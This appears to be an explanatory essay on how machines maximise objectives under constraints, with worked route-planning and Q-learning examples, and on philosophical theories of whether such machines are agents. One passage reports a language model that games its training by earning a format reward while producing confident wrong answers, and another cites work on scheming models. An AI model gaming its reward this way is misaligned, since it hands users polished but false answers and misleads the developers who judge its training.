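# Whether machines that maximise an objective under constraints are autonomous, and what agency means for machines without a will

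## How a machine maximises an objective under constraints

Engineers build many machines to make some quantity as large as possible while staying within limits. Navigation software looks for the fastest road that avoids tolls, a trading program looks for profit under a cap on losses, and a warehouse robot moves as many parcels as it can without coming too close to the staff. Their makers often call such machines "autonomous agents". Taken literally, that is a large claim, since an agent is something that acts rather than merely moves or is moved. "Autonomous" can mean anything from working unsupervised to living by one's own principles. Philosophers have long argued about what agency, intention and will require, mostly with human beings in mind. The answers also matter in practice, because they bear on who should be held responsible when such a machine causes harm.

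A machine that maximises an objective under constraints selects among actions, sometimes better than any person could, and even its builders may be unable to predict its choices. Yet someone else supplied both its objective and its constraints. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls this the "standard model" of artificial intelligence, in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest. Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us* gives the reasoning behind it, which is that machines, unlike humans, have no objectives of their own, so people gave them some. That premise might be false, or it might be true but matter less than it seems to, since humans did not choose all of their own goals either.

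### Objective, policy, reward, constraint

An *objective* is the quantity that people build, train or tell a system to make as large as possible. A *constraint* is a limit that the system's choices must respect, however much breaking it would increase the objective. A *maximiser* is a system that selects its behaviour by how well that behaviour serves an objective under constraints. This report uses words like "selects" and "seeks" as engineers do, without making any claim about minds.

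Most of the mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. At each step the system registers the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and then receives a number, the *reward*. The action may also change the state and therefore which rewards are available later, so an action that earns a low reward now can still be the right one. The system learns a *policy*, a rule that determines what it does in each situation. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, describe the aim as a policy that maximises expected cumulative reward, where "expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The learning algorithm starts with a poor policy, tries different actions, and adjusts the policy to favour those that led to more reward.

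To add a limit, the designer attaches a second number to each step, a cost. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the standard form, which goes back to a 1999 book by the mathematician Eitan Altman:

> maximise, over all policies π, the expected total reward J(π)
> subject to: the expected total cost C(π) is at most d

Both totals usually give later steps slightly less weight than earlier ones, which keeps the sums finite when the process has no end. The policies that meet the limit make up the feasible set, and the solution is the best policy in that set. The limit d is only a number, with no information about who chose it or why.

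### A worked example

A route planner, for example, sends a delivery van across town every morning. The reward measures speed. The cost is the number of minutes the van spends driving past a school, which the owner has limited to 2. Of the three possible routes, A has reward 10 and cost 4, B has reward 7 and cost 1, and C has reward 3 and cost 0.

Route A breaks the limit, so the best single route is B, with a reward of 7. But B uses only one of the two permitted minutes. Suppose the planner picks A with probability p and B otherwise. It then uses 4p + (1 − p) minutes on average, or 1 + 3p, which reaches the limit of 2 when p is one third. At that point the average reward is one third of 10 plus two thirds of 7, or 8, which is more than the planner gets by always picking B.

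No mixture does better. Subtract the cost from the reward for each route: A gives 6, B gives 6 and C gives 3. Any mixture therefore has an average reward of at most 6 plus its average cost. Since the average cost may not exceed 2, the average reward cannot exceed 8. The best policy mixes just two routes, which is an instance of a general result. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) cites a standard theorem that, in a finite problem with a single constraint, some optimal strategy is a random mixture of two strategies that involve no chance.

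If the owner relaxes the limit from 2 to 3, the planner can use A on two mornings in three, and the average reward rises from 8 to 9. The reward gained per extra minute allowed is called the *Lagrange multiplier* of the constraint, and here it is 1. The multiplier depends on the limit. With a limit between 0 and 1, the best policy mixes C and B, and each extra minute adds 4 units of reward. Above 4, an extra minute adds nothing, because the van already takes A every day. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret the multiplier as a price. When it is high, the system is giving up a lot of reward to stay within the limit.

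Under the optimal policy, the van spends four minutes passing the school one morning in three, double the owner's limit, because the limit applies only to the average across trips. A parent who took "two minutes" as a rule for every morning could fairly complain, even though the planner has solved its problem perfectly. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the mathematics, acknowledges that randomising is often too hard to get people to accept for this sort of reason. If a driverless car acts on a random choice, somebody will ask who is accountable for that choice.

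### Price, bound and filter

A designer can make a planner keep to a limit in more than one way, and the choice of method changes what the planner does. The simplest method is to multiply the quantity being limited by a penalty weight, subtract the result from each route's reward, and let the planner maximise what remains.

| Route | Reward | Cost | Score at price 0.5 | at price 1 | at price 2 | at price 5 |
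|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 | −10 |
| B | 7 | 1 | 6.5 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With a penalty of 0.5 per minute, the planner picks A and breaks the limit. At 2 it picks B. At 5 it picks C and gives up far more speed than the owner asked for. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (2020) describes the same pattern in learned policies, which tend to ignore the constraint when the penalty is too small and become over-cautious when it is too large.

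Setting the price at exactly 1, the multiplier, doesn't fix this. At that price, A and B tie, and so does every mixture of them, so a planner that takes A every morning maximises its priced reward at twice the permitted cost. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) calls the hope that the right price will be enough the "scalarization fallacy". The 2020 blog post compares the problem to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move with equal probability, every strategy earns the same on average, but only the even mixture leaves the opponent nothing to exploit.

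There is a mathematical reason to keep a machine's objective separate from its constraints. Many researchers in the field work from the reward hypothesis, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues) traces to Richard Sutton. It says that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. If this held without conditions, a constraint would be just another part of the objective, such as a penalty on school minutes alongside a reward for speed. But *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that no fixed reward function can express certain goals, and it includes constrained problems in the class it studies. This reason for the separation applies only when the best policy has to mix. For an owner content with B every morning, a fixed penalty of 2 would have been enough.

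Adjusting the penalty weight during training works better than fixing it. The training program raises the weight when the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it when there is slack, in proportion to the gap. For the van, a morning on A exceeds the limit by 2 and a morning on B leaves 1 to spare, so each A raises the weight twice as much as each B lowers it. The weight ends up hovering around 1, and the planner chooses A about one morning in three. This is the optimal policy on average, but at any given moment the planner's policy is either always A or always B. Moskovitz and colleagues saw the same switching in a simulated two-legged walker that had to keep its height under a threshold. Within a single training run, it swung between walking normally and lying on the ground. Their algorithm damps the swings so that the final policy, and not just the average over training, settles on the optimum.

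The second method writes the limit into the problem as a *bound*. For the van, the unknowns are a, b and c, the shares of mornings that go to each route. The solver maximises 10a + 7b + 3c subject to two conditions: the shares add up to 1, and 4a + b is at most 2. Ordinary linear programming gives a = 1/3, b = 2/3 and c = 0. Nobody has to guess the multiplier, because the solver computes it along with the solution. Kushwaha and colleagues show that the same technique solves any problem of this kind that is small enough and whose workings are known in advance.

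A *filter* is a separate component that removes the options that would break the limit before the planner compares the rest. If the limit applies to each trip, the filter removes A, and the planner compares B with C and picks B. The average reward is one unit lower than with the mixture, but the limit holds every morning. Designers want this stricter guarantee when even a single breach would be serious. Kushwaha and colleagues mention the torque on a robot's joints, where exceeding the limit once can ruin the hardware, and the distance a driverless car keeps from other vehicles. In such systems, a safety layer may correct the chosen action before it reaches the motors.

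Under a price, the planner subtracts an amount from the objective for time near the school. Under a bound, the school sets the edge of the region the solver searches, and under a filter it does not appear in the planner because A isn't on the list. The van spends less time near the school than it would under a planner without limits, at least once the price is high enough. None of these designs requires the planner to treat the school as a *reason*, in the philosophers' sense of a consideration that counts for or against an act and that one could cite to justify it. If the minutes near the school were relabelled as minutes spent passing a rival's shop, and the numbers stayed the same, the planner would make the same choices.

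A penalty is arguably fairly close to a reason. It counts against route A to some degree, and a large enough gain in speed can outweigh it, which is roughly how reasons behave. Knoks and Slavkovik allow that a negative reward can be described as a reason against an action, but they find the description strained, because reasons come in different kinds (a promise, a harm, a pleasure) and we should expect them to be more than numbers that always add up. They also note that "it maximized the reward" is an uninformative justification for anything a machine has done. The penalty reproduces the weighing of reasons, but not what the weights stand for.

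Machines can be built to do something closer to reasoning. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) designs a simulated robot that carries a package over a narrow bridge where people are walking. A filter can stop the robot from pushing anyone into the river. Dargasz adds a separate unit that takes in a morally relevant fact, such as a person on the bridge, and applies a rule to derive an obligation from it. The unit learns these rules, and how to rank them when they conflict, from a judge's corrections. Whether it responds to reasons or only manipulates symbols for them is open to dispute. But the filter would work without this unit, so building a machine that respects a limit is at least a separate engineering task from building one that has a reason to respect it.

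### Where the objective stands

A machine's objective may be in a training signal, in a quantity the machine computes while it runs, or in an instruction given in words. One machine can have a different objective in each place, so saying only that it "has" an objective doesn't specify which one is meant.

An objective used as a training signal shapes the machine's behaviour before anyone uses the machine. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes training as a kind of search for the policy that earns the most reward, with a reward function supplying the feedback. After training, the developer can delete the reward function and the policy will run just as before. The simplest policy is a lookup table that lists an action for each situation and contains no information about reward. Even during training, the signal comes from outside the learner. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement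 Learning*, the field's standard textbook, treats the computation of reward as part of the environment because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily.

Some systems compute their objective at run time. Route-finding software, for example, considers many possible sequences of turns, adds up a score for each, and keeps the best. The objective is a number in memory, and if a programmer changes the scoring rule, the software's behaviour changes at the next search. An instruction in words, such as "get me there by noon", has an effect only through a system that can process the sentence.

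A system trained on an objective need not represent it or seek it, because training strengthens whatever internal settings led to well-rewarded actions. Many different settings can produce the same actions in the situations that came up. One might contain an estimate of future reward, another might be a bundle of habits that happened to be rewarded, and a third might steer towards something that merely went along with reward in training. The reward signal does not distinguish between them where their behaviour matches. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) counts the third possibility as a basic difficulty even when the reward is perfectly correct. *Scheming AIs* (2023) says more generally that goal-directed models need not have reward as their goal, though it also describes it as natural to expect goals close to reward.

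The quantity that designers measure can also differ from the one they had in mind. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a language model that is rewarded both for correct answers and for putting its answers in the right format. If the problems are too hard for the model, it can earn only the format reward. Its format score rises to the maximum while its accuracy stays near zero, and it produces confident, well-presented wrong answers. Its developers would say that its objective was correctness, but in practice the training rewarded it almost entirely for format.

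### Four machines

Four machines differ enough in these respects to serve as test cases for agency, ownership of goals, intention, will and autonomy.

A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a set point and switches the heating on or off. One can describe it as minimising the gap between the two, and Russell's broad definition of an agent, an entity that perceives and acts, includes thermostats. But it is a maximiser only in a loose sense, because it does not rank options or compute a total, and its objective exists in the designer's description and the position of a dial.

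The *route planner* is the machine that plans the van's route. It computes its objective while it runs, and its limit can be a penalty, a bound or a filter. It does not learn, and every number it works with came from a person or a map.

The *game player* learned a board game by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Russell puts the number of positions at about 10¹⁹ in backgammon and 10¹⁷⁰ in Go, so nobody could have written out the right move for each. The software applies the rules of the game as a filter, offering the player only legal moves. Some game players also search ahead during play, but the simpler design, which is more useful here, plays the move its policy favours in the current position. Its programmers chose the reward but not the moves, which they often could not have found themselves.

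The *language-model agent* starts as a large neural network trained to predict the next word in a text. Its developers then train it further with rewards, which may come from people's ratings, from a second network that predicts those ratings, or from a program that checks the results. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that this is how developers typically train modern agentic systems. Finally, they connect it to tools such as a web browser or payment service, so that its text sets off actions in the world.

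Suppose a user tells the machine to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon and to spend no more than 400 euros. This request adds an objective to whatever the machine learned in training, and the cap may exist in several forms at once. The payment service may filter out anything above 400 euros, and training may have penalised ignoring a user's instructions. The cap is also stated in the request, which neither removes options nor subtracts from a score. The words affect the booking only through what the network does with them, so for this machine, unlike the van's planner, it is an open question whether the limit works as a reason or as one more influence on the output.

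## When pursuing a goal makes something an agent

Most philosophy of agency is about people, who make plans, regret them and argue about their motives. Philosophers who study *minimal agency* set these abilities aside and look for the most basic difference between things that act and things that do not. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates the problem with a glacier and a heart. A glacier changes its surroundings but cannot succeed or fail at anything. A heart can pump well or badly, but nobody thinks it is an agent. So an agent must be able to do better or worse at something and must also have some further feature, which philosophers disagree about. Candidates range from a simple loop of correction, which a thermostat has, to the ability to think about one's own reasons, which perhaps only people have.

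### Steering by error

The least demanding account came out of wartime engineering. Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of systems that reduce the gap between the current state and a target.

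In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) call behaviour purposeful when it can be interpreted as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A torpedo that homes in on a ship meets this definition. A clock was made for a purpose, but its behaviour is not purposeful in this sense because its hands do not move towards a final condition. A gun also fails to qualify, since it can be fired at random.

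The torpedo works by *negative feedback*. Signals from the target reach the steering mechanism, which turns the torpedo to reduce its error. The rudder responds to the present error, not to anything in the future. Rosenblueth and colleagues also noticed that animals and machines go wrong in the same way. A machine that overshoots while following a moving light will swing wider and wider until it misses. A patient with a diseased cerebellum makes similar swings when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, and spills the water.

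A thermostat passes this test easily. The language-model agent passes when a payment fails and it tries another card. The route planner is a less clear case, because it sets the route before the van leaves. Rosenblueth and colleagues count a similar case as purposeful, in which a snake strikes at a frog too fast for new information about the frog to alter the strike. The game player responds to each new position, but its policy maps positions to moves without computing how far it is from a win. Whether it steers by error depends on how strictly one defines "error".

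In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) objected that these definitions were too broad. The 1943 paper had counted any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour, so a still stone would "behave" whenever other things moved around it. A compass needle is a harder case, because it swings back to north when pushed aside, much as the torpedo swings back on course. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless process without tacitly relying on a human purpose.

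In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in their paper. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of a car chasing a man if sensors and controls steered the car instead of a driver. But they conceded the point about the compass. They could have excluded the needle, because their scheme reserved purpose for *active* behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy, and they agreed that the needle is passive. They still thought it desirable to treat its motion as purposeful, with its resting position as the goal.

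*Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (von Glasersfeld, 1990) argues that this concession was unnecessary. The magnetic field alone determines where a compass needle comes to rest, just as the wind determines the direction of a weathervane. A thermostat, however, contains a reference value and compares it with its sensor reading, so the same room temperature switches the heating on at one setting and leaves it off at another.

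Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, takes the objection much further. On theories of this kind, a goal-directed system has *plasticity*, meaning that it can reach its goal from different starting points or by different paths, and *persistence*, meaning that it compensates for disturbances. The kidneys and muscles that keep the water in a mammal's blood at about 90 per cent show both, but so does a marble in a bowl. The philosopher Ernest Nagel added conditions to exclude the marble, and Bedau finds a fault in each version. If the system must depend on two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because temperature alters its length while gravity pulls on the bob. If it must have two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum hung above a magnet qualifies. If the restoring forces must be independent of the disturbing ones, the pendulums are excluded but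 so are the kidneys, because in any working system of this kind the restoring forces balance the disturbing ones. Bedau attributes these failures to the attempt to define goals in purely descriptive terms, without mentioning value.

Von Glasersfeld's reference value works better here than Nagel's conditions, because none of these pendulums makes a comparison. But his account needs a way to distinguish a reference value from other parts that affect the outcome, such as the shape of the bowl, which also determines where the marble ends up. It also still counts the thermostat as goal-seeking, which won't satisfy anyone who thinks a thermostat doesn't act.

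### Predicting a thing by its goals

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a thing will do. One can work from its physics, which he called the physical stance, or from what its makers designed it to do, the design stance. The third way, the *intentional stance*, is to treat the thing as rational. One works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then expects it to do whatever serves those wants. For example, hardly anyone could predict a chess program's next move from the voltages in the chip, but a player who assumes that the program is trying to win and has noticed the undefended queen will often be right.

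Dennett denied that goals exist only in the eye of the beholder. "Real Patterns" (1991) gives his fullest argument, that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a list of every detail, whether or not anybody finds it. In an earlier essay he imagined Martians who could predict the path of every particle on Earth. By an immense calculation they could work out that a car would soon stop at a certain house, with two people and a bottle of wine in it. A human who had overheard a wife agree on the telephone that her husband would bring his boss home to dinner could make the same prediction in seconds. Dennett held that the Martians would have missed a real pattern, even though their prediction was correct.

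The thermostat is the hard case. Saying that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer yields a correct but almost worthless prediction, since anyone who knows what a thermostat is for would predict the same. The mental vocabulary also permits silly predictions, such as that the thermostat may not be in the mood today. Dennett saw no sharp line between a thermostat and a system that really represents the world around it, only a gradual increase in how much ascribing beliefs and desires explains.

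A critic can reasonably object that a test for agency is weak if it never quite excludes a thermostat. The best answer is probably to ascribe goals only where doing so adds to our understanding of the system. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* argues that ascribing to a pocket calculator the goal of calculating correctly adds nothing, because the calculator does not continually seek out or maintain any state. A thermostat does maintain a state, so it is harder to exclude than the calculator.

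How much the stance improves prediction also depends on what the predictor already knows. An engineer can predict the route planner's choice by rerunning its calculation, but a neighbour who can't do that does better by assuming that it favours speed and avoids the school. The stance helps even the game player's programmers a great deal, because the program's policy may consist of millions of numbers that a human reader can't interpret. Mathematical measures of agency are meant to remove this dependence on the observer.

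It is hard to decide which goal to ascribe to the language-model agent. Dung thinks the best way to predict a sufficiently complex foundation model, meaning a network trained broadly before any specialised use, is to ascribe to it the goal of accurate text prediction. Once developers have trained such a network further and a user has asked it for a flight, the goal "find the cheapest one under 400 euros" seems to predict its behaviour better. The intentional stance does at least base the goal on what a machine does rather than on what its developers intended. Anyone who ascribed the intended goal of correct answers to the language model that earned its reward through format alone would have predicted its behaviour badly.

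The intentional stance also leaves out how the behaviour comes about. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table. On the intentional stance, that machine has the same beliefs and desires as a person who would say the same things. Many people find this absurd, which is one reason for looking at causes inside the system.

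### Learning from the world

Fred Dretske, another American philosopher, thought that an action is behaviour governed by thought, and that only learning can put thought in charge. As Butlin sets out the theory, an output counts as an action when it meets three conditions:

1. The system has an internal state that correlates with some feature of the world.
2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
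3. It learns to do so partly *because* of the correlation.

A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets all three. Its visual system enters a particular state when red pellets are in view. At first the bird pecks at all sorts of things, but red pellets taste good, so that state becomes connected to pecking. This happens because the state tends to occur when pellets are present. For Dretske, the state now represents pellets, and it causes the pecking because of what it represents.

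A thermostat meets the first condition, since something inside it changes with the cold, but an engineer, rather than the thermostat's own experience, connected that change to the heating. Dretske's own example of a failure is the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. This response evolved, and the individual plant did not learn it. The route planner also fails because it does not learn. The game player and the language-model agent pass.

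Dennett asked why learning should matter so much, when evolution or design could set up the same connection. Replying that plants and thermostats would otherwise count as agents only repeats the verdict the theory is supposed to explain, and Butlin also finds this reply unsatisfying. He suggests that an agent must have some independence from the information its designers put into it. He admits that a full defence would need more, but accepts Dretske's claim that learning matters.

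Granting this point has a consequence that is hard to accept. Suppose a programmer, by chance, typed in exactly the table of moves that the game-playing program had learned. The two programs would always play identically, yet on Dretske's theory only the one that learned its moves would act. That is tolerable if we want to explain why a certain position produces a certain move, since the two programs have different histories. Someone who only wants to predict the machine's next move has little reason to care about that difference.

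Butlin argues that the theory is too broad even with the learning requirement. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. In training, it receives a picture and assigns a probability to each category. The training program then supplies the correct label and adjusts the network to make that label more likely next time. After enough pictures, some internal pattern correlates with pandas and produces the output "panda", and training has preserved this link because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions. Yet it seems to pursue no goal, and it has a function only in the way a heart does.

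(Dretske might have rejected the example for a different reason. In 1993 he wrote that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, on the ground that nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had mentioned learning in artificial networks in a book five years earlier.)

### Learning what an action leads to

AlexNet uses *supervised learning*, in which the feedback specifies the correct output and each input is independent of what the system did before. In reinforcement learning, the reward does not specify the correct output, and the system's actions affect its later inputs.

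Butlin uses this difference to add a requirement to Dretske's conditions. An agent must also be capable of *instrumental* behaviour, which means producing outputs because they contribute to good performance over a whole episode, such as a complete game. AlexNet cannot do this, because its training compares each output with one correct answer and takes no account of sequences. That would be true even if its labels affected which picture came next.

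A common method called Q-learning shows how a system can come to value an action for what it leads to. The program keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each action it computes an error:

> R + γQ(s',a') − Q(s,a)

R is the reward just received, s' is the new state, and a' is the action with the highest estimate there. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count slightly less. If the error is positive, the action turned out better than estimated, and the program raises Q(s,a).

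Suppose the game player can win by giving up a piece, closing off an escape and then making the winning move, and that the opponent always replies the same way. The win brings a reward of 1 and the earlier moves bring nothing. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and for simplicity the program corrects each estimate by the full error, though real systems correct by a fraction of it.

| Estimate | Give up a piece | Close the escape | Winning move |
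|---|---|---|---|
| After game 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After game 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After game 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the first game, only the last move gains credit, because the error there is 1 + 0 − 0. In the second, closing the escape leads to a position where the best move is worth 1, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0. In the third, the sacrifice leads to a position worth 0.9, so the sacrifice's estimate rises to 0.81. Credit has passed back two steps, to a move that earned no reward itself. If the game also gave points along the way, the program would now prefer the sacrifice to a move that earned 0.5 immediately and led to no further reward.

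The game player passes Butlin's test if training selected its moves for their tendency to bring reward later. It does not have to represent reward as its goal, or represent any goal at all.

The test sorts the four machines in an odd way. The route planner compares whole sequences of turns and will take a slow street to reach a fast road later, which looks instrumental, but it never learned to do this, so it fails. The game player passes, even though it doesn't look ahead and only plays the move with the best record. Dung defends the learning requirement by arguing that foresight adds to agency only if it comes with some flexibility, which a system with hard-wired instrumental relations lacks. This may be right, but a planner that can handle any new map seems flexible too.

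A language-model agent would fail Butlin's test after the first stage of its training and pass it after the second. In the first stage, the network learns to predict the next word, and the training text supplies the correct word every time, much as an image's label supplies the correct answer for AlexNet. In the second, developers reward the network for finishing tasks, so a completed booking can reinforce a search query made many steps earlier.

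### Acting for reasons

Some learning systems use a model of their environment to search ahead, rather than relying only on a record of how well each move has worked. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that such systems can act for reasons. They represent which states follow from which actions and how valuable those states are, and use both to choose. They therefore act on facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals.

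The difference can show in behaviour if the rules change so that the opponent's escape stays open. A player that searches ahead with the new rules would stop sacrificing the piece at once, while one that relies on stored values would keep sacrificing it until enough defeats had lowered its estimate of the move's value.

Dung accepts that this ability matters but says that acting for reasons takes more. When a person reaches for a cup, their brain also works out the consequences of possible movements, through processes they can neither reflect on nor consciously experience. If calculating outcomes were enough, those processes would count as acting for reasons too. Dung therefore asks first for beliefs, meaning states of information that the system can combine with one another and with different motives, and can correct given new evidence. He thinks some present or near-future learning systems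 might have these. Second, he asks that the system be able to represent its reasons *as* reasons, and to endorse or reject them on reflection. He considers the two together sufficient for acting intentionally but leaves open whether a system could do so in some other way.

This disagreement is partly about words, since Butlin grants that philosophers often mean something more demanding by intentional action. It is also about what the notion of a reason is for. Looking ahead is enough if reasons only need to explain why a machine dropped a losing sacrifice, but not if the machine should also be able to reconsider whether something is a good reason. The route planner uses the fact that route A is faster, but it cannot evaluate whether speed should count.

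### Scoring agency along several dimensions

These theories disagree partly because each uses a different feature to decide whether something is an agent. One response is to make the answer depend explicitly on how the system is described, as Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders do in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They set three criteria. A system is *interactive* if it and its environment can act on each other, *autonomous* if it can change its state without an outside event directly causing the change, and *adaptable* if its interactions can change its rules for changing state. An ordinary thermostat is interactive, but it switches only when the temperature or the dial changes, and its rule stays the same.

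Floridi and Sanders tie each verdict to a *level of abstraction*, the set of features that an observer takes into account. Someone who watches the game player train sees its play improve with experience and would call it adaptable. A programmer who reads the code sees a learning algorithm whose instructions stay the same, so at that level it is not adaptable. Once training stops, the game player is no longer adaptable at the first level either. Butlin would still count it as an agent, because he judges by its history. The language-model agent's network usually stays fixed during use, but a user's correction stays in its working text and changes what it does next. The user may therefore find it adaptable when an engineer looking only at the network does not.

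Dung gives up the single verdict and scores a system on five dimensions. *Goal-directedness* is minimal if ascribing goals helps to predict the system, and high if the system separately represents the value of outcomes and the ways to reach them. *Autonomy* starts with the ability to set oneself in motion and rises as the system relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge. *Efficacy* is the power to affect the world without somebody else's help. *Planning* requires a learned sensitivity to what actions lead to, and grows with the length of the plans. *Intentionality* is acting for reasons in his demanding sense. Applied to the four machines, his definitions give roughly these scores:

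| Dimension | Thermostat | Route planner | Game player | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | minimal | high | minimal | at least minimal |
| Autonomy | minimal | low | minimal or higher | minimal or higher |
| Efficacy | high, within one room | none, if a driver follows its directions | low (a virtual board) | depends on its tools and permissions |
| Planning | none | none, since it never learned | minimal | more than minimal |
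| Intentionality | none | none | none | disputed |

Some of these scores look strange. The thermostat scores higher on efficacy than the game player because it heats a real room without help, and a machine whose only function is to plan scores zero for planning. Dung can accept some odd scores, since he denies that it always makes sense to ask which of two systems has *more* agency. The zero for planning seems harder to defend, and it results entirely from the learning requirement.

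The last column differs from what Dung says about language models because he had chatbots in mind. He writes that ChatGPT starts acting only once someone prompts it, and that language models without additions lack even minimal efficacy because they only produce text for people to act on. Neither point applies to the tool-using agents of 2026. An agent that watches fares overnight and books when the price drops does need someone to start it, but so does the videogame program that Dung counts as minimally autonomous, and both then continue without further prompting.

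The agent's efficacy depends on what the user allows. If she must approve each purchase, she keeps full control, and on Dung's scale the agent lacks even minimal efficacy. If she only supervises and can step in, it has a low degree of efficacy. If nobody is watching, the scale gives no clear answer, because Dung reserves the top level for direct action on the physical world, and a payment is neither a physical action nor a move in a virtual game. Disconnecting the payment service would remove the agent's efficacy without changing the network itself. Dung accepts a similar result for people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes. They lack efficacy but are still agents, because they score high on everything else.

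A chatbot without tools does not clearly have such scores. The language-model agent can write out its reasons for choosing a flight, criticise them and pick another, which resembles the reflection that Dung asks for. But he also requires that the reasons be states that cause the behaviour, and a written explanation may have little to do with what produced the choice, even when the agent has a browser and a credit card.

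## Formal tests that separate agents from mechanisms

One can describe a falling stone as minimising its height, and any other behaviour as maximising some reward. A reward of one point for whatever the thing does and none for the alternatives is enough. A reward of zero for every outcome also works, because nothing could score higher. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, which one can describe as having that goal.

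If everything is a maximiser in this sense, we learn nothing about the route planner by calling it one. Under Dennett's intentional stance, we attribute goals to a system only when doing so helps us predict its behaviour, but this doesn't settle how to measure that help. Three papers, each with at least one author at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, propose calculations or experiments based on the idea.

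### Comparing two explanations

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, watch a system from outside and compare two kinds of explanation. A *device* follows a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An *agent* has a goal and usually takes the best available action towards it. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

> P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

where G is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agent hypotheses, and D is the same average over the device hypotheses. Ideally, shorter descriptions carry more weight in these averages. A description that takes ℓ bits to write down gets a weight of 2 to the power −ℓ, so a long explanation wins only if it predicts much better than a short one.

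This rules out the stone as an agent, because someone who says it wants to reach the ground must still explain why it follows a parabola, while Newton's laws give the path directly. The thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when the room is colder than the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. By this reasoning the network is an agent, although it only reacts to the current position.

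Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves around a small simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each device rule sets the next move based on the last move and whatever is directly ahead, which allows about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. The agent hypotheses cover only four goals, one for each balloon, and allow for mistakes.

| What the triangle did | Probability of device | Probability of agent |
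|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The figures are rounded. The direct trip to the magenta balloon was about 940 times more probable under the agent hypotheses than under the device hypotheses. The clumsy trip to the blue balloon still counted as an agent's because that balloon is hard to reach at all. In the last row, neither kind of explanation fits random movement well, but the formula has no third option, so the less bad one gets 0.92.

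The result also depends on which hypotheses are compared. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned back for a different one. When every agent hypothesis assumed a single fixed goal, the device explanation fitted better. When Orseau and colleagues added agents that can change goals, the probability that the triangle was an agent rose to 1.00 for the same path.

Weighting descriptions by length has a further problem if it ignores computing time. A device description could contain a general program for finding the best action, followed by a goal. Every agent could then also be described as a device by adding a fixed number of bits, and no amount of evidence could favour the agent description by more than those bits. One remedy is to give less weight to descriptions that take long to run. Orseau and colleagues also suggest that the weights could reflect the observer's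 computing limits and background knowledge, and they call the resulting probability subjective.

### Changing what actions lead to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to this approach. If a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, its behaviour already has a very short description, and no goal can shorten it further. The method also relies only on what the system actually does, so a lucky result can be mistaken for the pursuit of a goal. For example, a rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly is optimal for stopping the water.

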